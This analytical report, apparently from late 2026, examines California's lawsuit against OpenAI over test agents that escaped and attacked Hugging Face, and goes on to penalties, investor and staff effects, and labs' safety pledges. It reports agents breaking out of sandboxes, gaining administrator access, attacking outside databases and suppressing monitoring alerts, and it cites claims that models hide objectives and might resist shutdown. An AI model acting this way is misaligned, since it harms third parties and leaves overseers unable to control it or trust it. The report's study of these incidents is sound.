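The letter, dated 4 August, was the states' first joint response. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states that wanted transparency and accountability from the company. It wrongly says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, when the agents in fact escaped during testing. The difference matters legally because consumer law usually concerns products that a company sells, so officials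 who wanted to use it had to explain how an internal test could mislead or harm the public.

If OpenAI replied to the coalition, its reply does not appear to be public. Members of Congress also sent the company letters and had trouble getting full answers. Iowa sued OpenAI in October over how it designed and marketed ChatGPT, not over the attack.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to continuing to work with the office and would provide information about the attack and the company's response. Within seven weeks, the state accused OpenAI of withholding that information.

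### What California alleges

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation; and up to 100 parties the state may name later.

Suing the nonprofit puts Bonta in an awkward position because his office is also responsible for protecting its charitable assets, and any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of them. But the nonprofit controls the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, so a court order that left out the nonprofit might not cover the people with the most formal authority over safety.

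The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers allege that OpenAI misled its customers and the public in several ways:

- It assured people that it maintained appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
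- It described its monitoring of models as robust.
- It said that it tested models in secure environments, which the state takes to mean environments strong enough to stop the models from breaking out.
- It gave the impression that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during testing, although it knew the models could behave destructively and deceptively. According to the complaint, agents had already escaped and misused other people's systems before the attack, and OpenAI ignored or missed those escapes. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. That undermines any promise of constant oversight, unless the promise was narrower than the state suggests.

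The exact wording of OpenAI's statements will therefore be important. The state's lawyers summarise the assurances in their own words in the complaint's introduction. A company that said it "monitors" its tests has promised less than one that said people watch them around the clock. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If OpenAI did the same, the court may have to decide whether a reasonable reader would have understood that from its assurances.

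Under the Unfair Competition Law, California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, only that its practices were likely to deceive members of the public. The state notes that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. These warnings help show that OpenAI could foresee the attack, but they could also make it harder to claim that the public thought its work was harmless. The state's better argument is that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions, even though it was honest about the danger.

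The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on computers connected to the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI can reply that its hacking tests have considerable social value, since looking for dangerous capabilities was part of both the White House commitments and the Seoul pledges. The state would presumably answer that neither called for testing models in an environment the models could leave.

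Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance case against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it thought the state was stretching the law to cover a product. The California precedent helps Bonta more, but the paint in that case was still on the walls of people's homes, while OpenAI can say that the Hugging Face attack is over and that it has strengthened its safeguards. The state therefore relies heavily on other incidents to show a continuing danger.

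### The figure of 80 incidents

Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company recently told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* overstates this as "at least 80 reported cyber incidents". IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

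The public doesn't know what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. An agent that opened a forbidden website and a group of agents that broke into a government database might each count as one incident. The complaint mentions some serious examples besides Hugging Face, including attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. In another example, agents gained administrator-level access to important OpenAI systems.

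Bonta's total, though rough, is more than Congress is known to have obtained. Representative Casar had complained in September that OpenAI would not count the times its internal models had exceeded their limits. He had only a letter to press the company with, while the state had subpoenas. Bonta's figure doesn't exactly answer Casar's question, because it covers testing and Casar asked about internal use.

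California says the subpoenas still produced very little. The complaint describes OpenAI's response as publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Some of those reports may be the same public material that the state found inadequate.

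Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish long reports and still refuse to hand over its incident log. The accusation is awkward for OpenAI because on 16 September it had published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported.

The complaint's title page lists no separate claim for obstruction. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas. He sued instead, which gave him the right to demand documents and question witnesses under a court's supervision, although OpenAI can still object to particular requests.

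### Why SB 53 and the 2025 agreement are missing

The complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. Press accounts likewise describe two claims, neither of them under SB 53 or the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with Bonta in October 2025. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the state can use a breach of almost any other law to prove an "unlawful" business practice. But the allegation that OpenAI let agents enter other people's systems without permission seems closer to ordinary computer-crime law.

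One allegation does resemble a breach of SB 53. The state's lawyers write that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate the law if those policies were part of its published framework. They don't make that connection in the introduction. Bonta doesn't appear to have explained publicly why he left SB 53 out, but the law itself suggests several reasons.

SB 53 deals with the risk of catastrophes such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and the attack is not known to have caused anything close to either. Bonta could argue that it belonged in the fourth category of critical safety incident, which covers deception by a model. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception might not protect OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But Bonta would have to prove both that the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and that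 this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incident OpenAI reported in October, in which it caught agents suppressing monitoring alerts, may fit this category better.

The ban on misleading statements is similarly limited to statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, so it might not cover an assurance that a test environment is secure. The Unfair Competition Law has no such restriction and no good-faith exemption.

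SB 53's penalty section also doesn't let a judge grant the remedy Bonta most wants, an order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests models. Both laws named on the complaint's title page allow such orders.

Evidence may also have been a problem. Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of the 80 cases or believed it had to. If the state doesn't know what happened in each case, it can't easily show which ones OpenAI should have reported.

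A breach of the memorandum would be hard to prove without internal records of what OpenAI's directors knew and why they acted as they did. Bonta may be holding back that claim until the company hands over more documents. Suing over the deal would also be uncomfortable for him, because he had presented it as putting safety first, and a year later his lawyers alleged that OpenAI had done the opposite "time and again".

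### Whether California singled out OpenAI

Boone reported that Pusateri's main objection to the suit was that California had singled out one company for a problem the other leading labs have found too. The claim that other labs have found the problem is well supported. Anthropic has disclosed that its models broke into outside organisations during tests. Reuters reports that several AI companies have disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

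Bonta may not have ignored other developers. He said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The office also said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. He may still sue another developer, and he had reasons to start with OpenAI, including the scale of the Hugging Face attack and the company's alleged refusal to answer questions.

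The reply also doesn't address the deception claim. If every developer struggles to control its agents, OpenAI had more reason to be careful about what it promised. Its argument is stronger against the nuisance claim and against any order that would restrict OpenAI but not its competitors.

California has a financial interest in treating the industry gently. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. That interest makes it harder to dismiss the suit as an easy way for the state to raise money, though it doesn't show that the allegations are true.

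Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have brought a broader case than Bonta's. Their complaint, dated four days before his, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies of breaking the same Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent their technology from causing harm.

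Some of their examples involve Anthropic, such as a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police and its model's access to paywalled Georgia vote counts. They also rely on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic's statement to prospective investors on 10 November that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

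Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, but money spent on the lawsuit doesn't count. The nonprofits also can't collect civil penalties, and they are asking only for court orders. Their case is broader than Bonta's but probably harder to win, because they are asking a judge to restrain a whole industry.

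By early December, no court had ruled on either suit, and no formal answer from OpenAI to California's complaint appears to be public. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Reuters reported in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". Several other attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, but none is known to have joined his suit.

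### What the penalties could amount to

California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends mostly on what a judge counts as a violation, and OpenAI's revenue is uncertain too. Its finance chief said annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion. Both figures are recent sales projected over a full year, so they can be much higher than the company's revenue in the previous twelve months.

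The table uses $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. The counts of violations are illustrations, not predictions.

| Law | Assumption | Maximum | Time OpenAI would need to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | One violation by each of the two named defendants for each of 80 incidents | $400,000 | 3 minutes |
| SB 53 | One violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
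| SB 53 | One violation for each of 80 incidents | $80 million | 10 hours |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of $70 billion in turnover | $2.1 billion | 11 days |
| Unfair Competition Law | One violation by each named defendant for each of a million misled people | $5 billion | 26 days |

If a court counted each incident as one violation, SB 53 would allow penalties 200 times larger than the Unfair Competition Law would, so Bonta probably didn't choose the older law for its penalty per incident. The older law allows much larger penalties if the court instead counts each misleading statement, or each person who received one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each under the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law.

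California would still find it difficult to prove a million violations by OpenAI. Johnson & Johnson distributed brochures and other marketing that the state could count, while many ChatGPT users may never have read anything about how OpenAI tests its models. Judges must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much money the defendant has. OpenAI's size could therefore support a higher penalty, but the maximum in the last row is unlikely.

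The EU figure is also uncertain. The European Commission would base a fine on the previous financial year's turnover, so a fine imposed in 2026 would depend on 2025 turnover. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, but the ceiling would probably be lower because OpenAI did not earn at that rate all year.

A court order could hurt OpenAI more than any of these penalties. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, which might delay new ones. The judge would have to decide what "safely" means in practice, although SB 53 leaves most of that to the companies. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would be hard to calculate for experimental models it had not yet sold.

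## Effects on customers, investors and hiring

The penalties California is seeking could amount to only a few minutes of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI could lose far more if customers, investors and staff went elsewhere, which they can do without a court ruling.

Reputational damage would show up in several kinds of data. Subscribers would cancel, or businesses would move their work to a competitor. Investors would pay less for shares or attach conditions to their money, such as outside safety audits. More staff would resign, and recruits would turn down offers or ask for higher pay. Measuring any of these effects requires a comparison with what would have happened without the controversy, which nobody can observe.

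### OpenAI's growth through its controversies

| Period | Main controversies | Valuation | Revenue and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2024 | Compute pledge, exit contracts, GPT-4o testing | $157 billion (October) | 200 million weekly users (August); about $6 billion in annualised revenue |
| 2025 | Shorter safety tests, the Raine family's lawsuit, subpoenas to nonprofits | $300 billion (March); $500 billion (October) | 800 million weekly users (October); over $20 billion in annualised revenue |
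| January–March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | $852 billion (March) | About $5.7 billion in revenue |
| April–June 2026 | Musk trial, Florida's lawsuit | $852 billion (May) | About $6.7 billion in revenue |
| July–September 2026 | Hugging Face attack, paused training | $1.4 trillion sought (September) | $10 billion in revenue |
| October–November 2026 | Firing of three safety researchers, lawsuits by ten states | $1.25 trillion (6 November) | About 1.2 billion weekly users |

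The 2026 valuations come mainly from Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for the third-quarter revenue. The revenue figures for the previous two quarters are estimates based on growth of 18 percent in the second quarter and roughly 50 percent in the third, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. The last user count is also an estimate, based on OpenAI telling investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying users, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

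The $10 billion quarter also casts doubt on the September report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was near $70 billion. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says the company told investors it was roughly $50 billion at the end of September, which fits the quarterly total better.

OpenAI's valuation rose about eightfold in two years, so none of these disputes stopped it from growing. They may still have cost it money. If they reduced its third-quarter revenue by $500 million, for example, revenue would have grown by about 56 percent without them instead of 49 percent, and no outsider could have detected the loss from total revenue. That loss would be more than six times the $80 million in penalties that SB 53 would allow for 80 violations.

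A fair test would compare OpenAI with a similar company that grew in the same market without the scandals. Anthropic comes closest, and its revenue grew by 47 percent in the same quarter, almost as fast as OpenAI's. But Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models that July, and the two companies calculate revenue differently. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the Hugging Face attack also hurt Anthropic's sales, comparing the two companies would understate how much the attack cost OpenAI.

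### Why customers switched

OpenAI had its highest quarterly revenue to date in the quarter when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Bloomberg credits competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* also credits newer models and business products.

OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, the month of the attack, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Ordinary competition is a likelier reason than a need to keep wary customers, because Anthropic also cut the price of its Opus models in September, and AI text-processing prices had fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024. If OpenAI did have to charge less to keep those customers, part of the cost of its damaged reputation would be hidden in its operating loss, which grew to $10.9 billion.

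Anthropic's slowdown had little to do with safety either. Its quarterly growth fell from about 145 percent to 47 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi blames unpopular versions of its Opus model, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra and customers' objections to how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model. This is one commentator's view, but it fits the reports about OpenAI.

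Developers can switch models quickly. On Vercel, a platform for developers, the share of text traffic handled by freely downloadable models rose from 13 percent in April 2026 to more than half in August. Price probably explains most of that shift, and nothing about it suggests that buyers were punishing a broken promise.

OpenAI's growth slowed to 18 percent in the second quarter, while the Musk trial and Florida's lawsuit were in the news, so that quarter is a better place to look for lost business. But OpenAI was also losing ground to Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have helped it win some of those customers, though Axios doesn't give that as the reason.

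A consumer boycott could easily go unnoticed in these figures. More than 90 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay, so a free user who leaves in protest takes away little subscription revenue. Cancellations by paying subscribers in the weeks after a scandal would be much better evidence, but they can't be seen in the total of 100 million paying users because new subscribers may have replaced those who left.

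In the clearest case of a customer punishing an AI company over principle, the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to loosen its rules. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

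*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as warning of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, however the courts decide. Other customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contract protections. The company still raised $65 billion in May at a $965 billion valuation, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

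### What investors paid

OpenAI's autumn fundraising is the most likely example of a financial penalty. The company wanted at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but later cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion and accepted a valuation 11 percent lower. It was raising money right after a summer of break-ins, while training of its best models was on hold.

Nairametrics instead cites investors' worries about whether the industry could sustain its infrastructure spending. Anthropic's experience supports that explanation. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that people were discussing a $2 trillion valuation for the company in early October, but its offer price in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares promised to staff. That fall of a quarter was steeper than OpenAI's,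 though the comparison is rough because nobody had paid either starting price. OpenAI's new valuation was also 47 percent higher than in March, and was in place ten days before California sued.

OpenAI suffered one financial consequence that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed to safety. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). Later that month he said that OpenAI first had to be able to "make confident safety claims". He also argued that listing now could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe*).

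Safety may not have been the only reason OpenAI delayed its IPO. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received other listings first, and the company lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The delay keeps OpenAI out of the largest pool of capital, but private investors welcomed the chance to buy in before a listing. Those investors also have expectations, so staying private doesn't remove the pressure Altman described.

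### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company that sells shares to the public in the US must tell buyers what could go wrong. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Facebook (now Meta) used when it went public.

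Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown. It also said that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned might decline because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

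These warnings carry more legal weight than a blog post. The State of AI points out that discussing extinction had done Anthropic little harm and had even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus exposes a company to shareholder lawsuits. But that liability also gives a company a reason to list every conceivable danger, since shareholders will find it harder to claim that it hid a risk it had warned them about. A long list is therefore poor evidence that investors demanded more caution. Thezvi, however, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

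Investors were keen to buy Anthropic's shares. The company priced them at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest IPO on record. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, still 17 percent above the offer price, on a day when US indexes hit seven-month lows.

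Anthropic's investors accepted unusually little control. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission, elects four of the seven directors. PitchBook (2026) had listed the trust's status among the unknowns the prospectus would have to clarify. Public shareholders can sell their shares if Anthropic breaks a safety promise, or if it keeps one at their expense, but they can't outvote the founders.

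The share price also reflects very little of the worst risks, which the most serious safety commitments address. As thezvi observes, if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Investors have no financial reason to pay less for a share because of that risk, since nobody would be left to spend the savings.

Insurers could penalize careless developers by charging them more or refusing to cover them, but only for losses small enough to insure, such as damage from a single break-in. Anthropic has warned that a catastrophe could be too large for the insurance industry to cover. That would be true however careful the company was, so the warning doesn't show that insurers distinguish between safe and unsafe developers.

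### Share prices after incidents

Economists usually measure the effect of bad news on a listed company with an event study. They estimate how closely the share normally follows the market, use that to predict its return on the day of the news, and treat the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect.

Google's missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to measure investors' reactions. TechCrunch reported Google's explanation on 3 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent because of President Trump's new tariffs. Fortune's article was published on 9 April, when the index rose 9.5 percent after he paused most of them. If an economist assumed that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, normally move 1.2 percent for each 1 percent move in the market, instead of 1.1 percent, the predicted return for 9 April would change by almost one percentage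 point. A late document about one model would be unlikely to move the share price by that much.

Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors seem to have feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft in AI, rather than that its chatbot was dangerous.

Research on other industries suggests why AI safety lapses might not hurt a company's share price. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied penalties that British regulators announced against listed firms. Shareholders lost about nine times the value of the penalty on average when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but share prices did not fall when it had harmed third parties.

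Many of the disputes over AI promises are closer to the second kind. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test, and ChatGPT's subscribers lost nothing in the attack. On this theory, the lawsuits over teenagers who used ChatGPT are a bigger commercial threat, because the people harmed were OpenAI's own users. But financial firms depend on trust in a way that software companies may not, so the British result may not carry over exactly.

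Anthropic's listing will make it easier to study how incidents affect share prices. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have large businesses outside AI, whereas Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from AI tools, so its share price should move more visibly after an incident.

### Staff who move between companies

According to 2025 figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, about 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

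This fits the idea that OpenAI's disputes over safety led it to lose staff, but there are other possible explanations. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so some recruits were probably joining people they knew. Google DeepMind's rate was almost the same as Anthropic's, although PauseAI and 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments that year. Meta had the worst rate, and it has faced fewer public disputes over frontier safety than OpenAI. The figures also predate the Hugging Face attack.

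Pay and principle are hard to separate as motives because they often favored the same choice. By May 2026 Anthropic had both a stronger reputation for safety and a higher valuation than OpenAI, so an engineer who moved there from OpenAI could have been motivated by either. People's sacrifices are better evidence of their motives than their statements. Kokotajlo risked his equity and Coxon left without any, whereas Leike went to a competitor and probably gave up less.

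According to The State of AI, Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and told the Wall Street Journal that its work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. His case suggests that a reputation for safety can help a company recruit people who worry about AI, but that it may lose them sooner when it falls short.

The IPO will make departures harder to interpret. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and most existing holders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing. If many employees resign in the middle of 2027, they may simply have been waiting to sell their shares.

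### Whether caution pays

Anthropic is the main evidence for the view that markets reward caution. It warns about its own technology more than most companies do, gave up government business to keep its restrictions, and then held the largest IPO on record. But investors may have bought the shares for its growth, despite the warnings.

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", Yeni Şafak reports. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic had delayed those models, some customers would have kept using older ones, so it wouldn't have lost all of that revenue. Even so, delaying a model by a few months for extra testing puts far more revenue at risk than any broken promise has visibly cost OpenAI.

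Markets seem to reward caution when the cautious company also has the best product, but I know of no sign in these figures that they punish a company with a good product for breaking a safety promise.

Money from investors could still make it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Shareholders can't overrule him, but Anthropic still has to pay its suppliers. It owes $69.8 billion within twelve months, mostly for computing, which is about what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its existing cash, the IPO and a $26 billion private share sale give it more than three times what it owes, so it could survive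 a long delay if it chose one.

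## Whether criticism changed what companies did next

Customers and investors gave the companies little commercial reason to be more careful after a lapse, yet some of them did behave differently afterwards. A company's next comparable decision under similar pressure is much better evidence of change than a statement it issues in the middle of a scandal, when companies usually promise to do better. If a company published a safety report late, for example, the test is whether it published the next one on time without a reporter having to ask.

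| Response | What the company does | What its next comparable decision looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the specific complaint | Publishes the missing document or withdraws the offending term | Could go either way, because the repair covers only one case |
| Building a lasting process | Gives the task to a team, a fixed procedure or an outsider | The company does the task on time and unprompted |
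| Rewording the commitment | Changes the text, or announces a new reading of it | Conduct that would have broken the old wording fits the new one |
| Repeating the lapse | Promises improvement or says nothing | The same shortfall happens again |
| Disputing the charge | Denies that it broke a promise | The company follows its own reading, or quietly adopts the critics' |

OpenAI's withdrawal of its exit contracts in 2024 counts as a repair. Many responses fit more than one category, since a company can deny a breach and still change what it does. New laws also complicate the comparison. SB 53 has required timely reports since January 2026, so a company that reports on time after that date may only be obeying the law.

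### Google after Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to Nolan and Kahn, Google had given earlier generations of Gemini to AISI, the UK government's testers, so its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 was a step backwards. It published the model card 22 days after the release and gave AISI the model only after the public had it. These late steps addressed the complaint for that model only.

When Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published the model card at launch. In its announcement, Google said it had given AISI early access, and it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside assessors. British parliamentarians had asked for such names less than three months earlier. Google had denied breaking any promise, but for this release it did most of what its critics wanted.

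Google did less well in February 2026 with its update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, a release that was harder to classify. It relied on its evaluations of the older model and published no new ones. Google had defended the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release experimental, and it defended Deep Think by saying that the underlying model wasn't new. Its improvement therefore seems limited to launches that Google describes as new models. It is unclear what testing AISI did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed a week after the Deep Think update, or on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced in September 2026.

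Google has also let outsiders examine models that it uses internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. In July 2025, Clark had welcomed another Google plan, to publish safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is unclear whether Google has published one.

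The order of events suggests that criticism helped, since Google released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, with its documents after the press and then parliament complained. But Google signed the EU's code of practice in the same period, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks before the model came out, so Google had a legal reason to start publishing on time regardless of the criticism.

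### OpenAI's reports and its framework

OpenAI had similar trouble with late reports in early 2025. It published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the release and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1. That May it opened a safety evaluations hub, a web page with test results for its models. The hub makes it easier to compare models over time, but OpenAI says the results cover a subset of its tests, are "only intended to provide a snapshot", and should be read alongside its system cards. The hub was a lasting process, but it didn't solve the problem critics had raised, because it couldn't replace a missing system card.

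OpenAI's timing had improved by February 2026, when it released the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, as SB 53 by then required. Criticism shifted to the card's contents when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its own framework called for.

OpenAI disputed the charge and reworded the commitment at the same time. The new model's system card gave a narrower reading of when the safeguards applied. This is a weak way to clarify a rule, because the company announced the new reading just when it needed one. The Midas Project's Tyler Johnston told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

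It is unclear whether OpenAI has since changed the disputed sentence. Axios reported in August 2026 that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. If the new version adopts OpenAI's reading of that sentence, the critics will have lost the argument over its meaning, but they will have a clearer text to hold the company to.

### xAI's late framework

xAI missed two deadlines for a full safety framework before publishing one in August 2025. In the framework's first test a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model's dishonesty score was above the framework's limit.

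A year later, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly rating of AI companies, still found no procedure at xAI that connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. xAI had adopted a framework, but it did little to constrain the company. The most plausible reason xAI published it is the law, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect the same month, August 2025. The institute also observed that several companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

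### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor and Transformer reported at the time.

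Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors carried on. On this view, a pause by the most careful developer only lets less careful ones set the pace. This argument depends largely on whether one company's pause would influence the others, and there is little evidence either way because no leading developer had tried a long pause.

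Critics replied that a pledge to stop is most useful when it doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The index's reviewers called the change a "moving goalpost", recommended that Anthropic reverse it, and said that such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The duty to pause now depends on having a significant lead, so it might never apply if several companies are close together. The new wording is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments Anthropic signed, which contain no exception for competition.

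Anthropic announced the change openly, so this is a clear case of rewording, and no particular lapse or criticism seems to have prompted it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

The new policy did help outsiders, because Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about models that automate research. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report as its updated review anticipated, and it published both versions of that review and explained the differences. An outside reviewer with access could therefore change a document in weeks, whereas campaigners had failed for months to get an answer about other documents. But METR assessed whether Anthropic's argument about risk was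 sound, not whether the company would stop if it wasn't.

### Ratings before the summer of 2026

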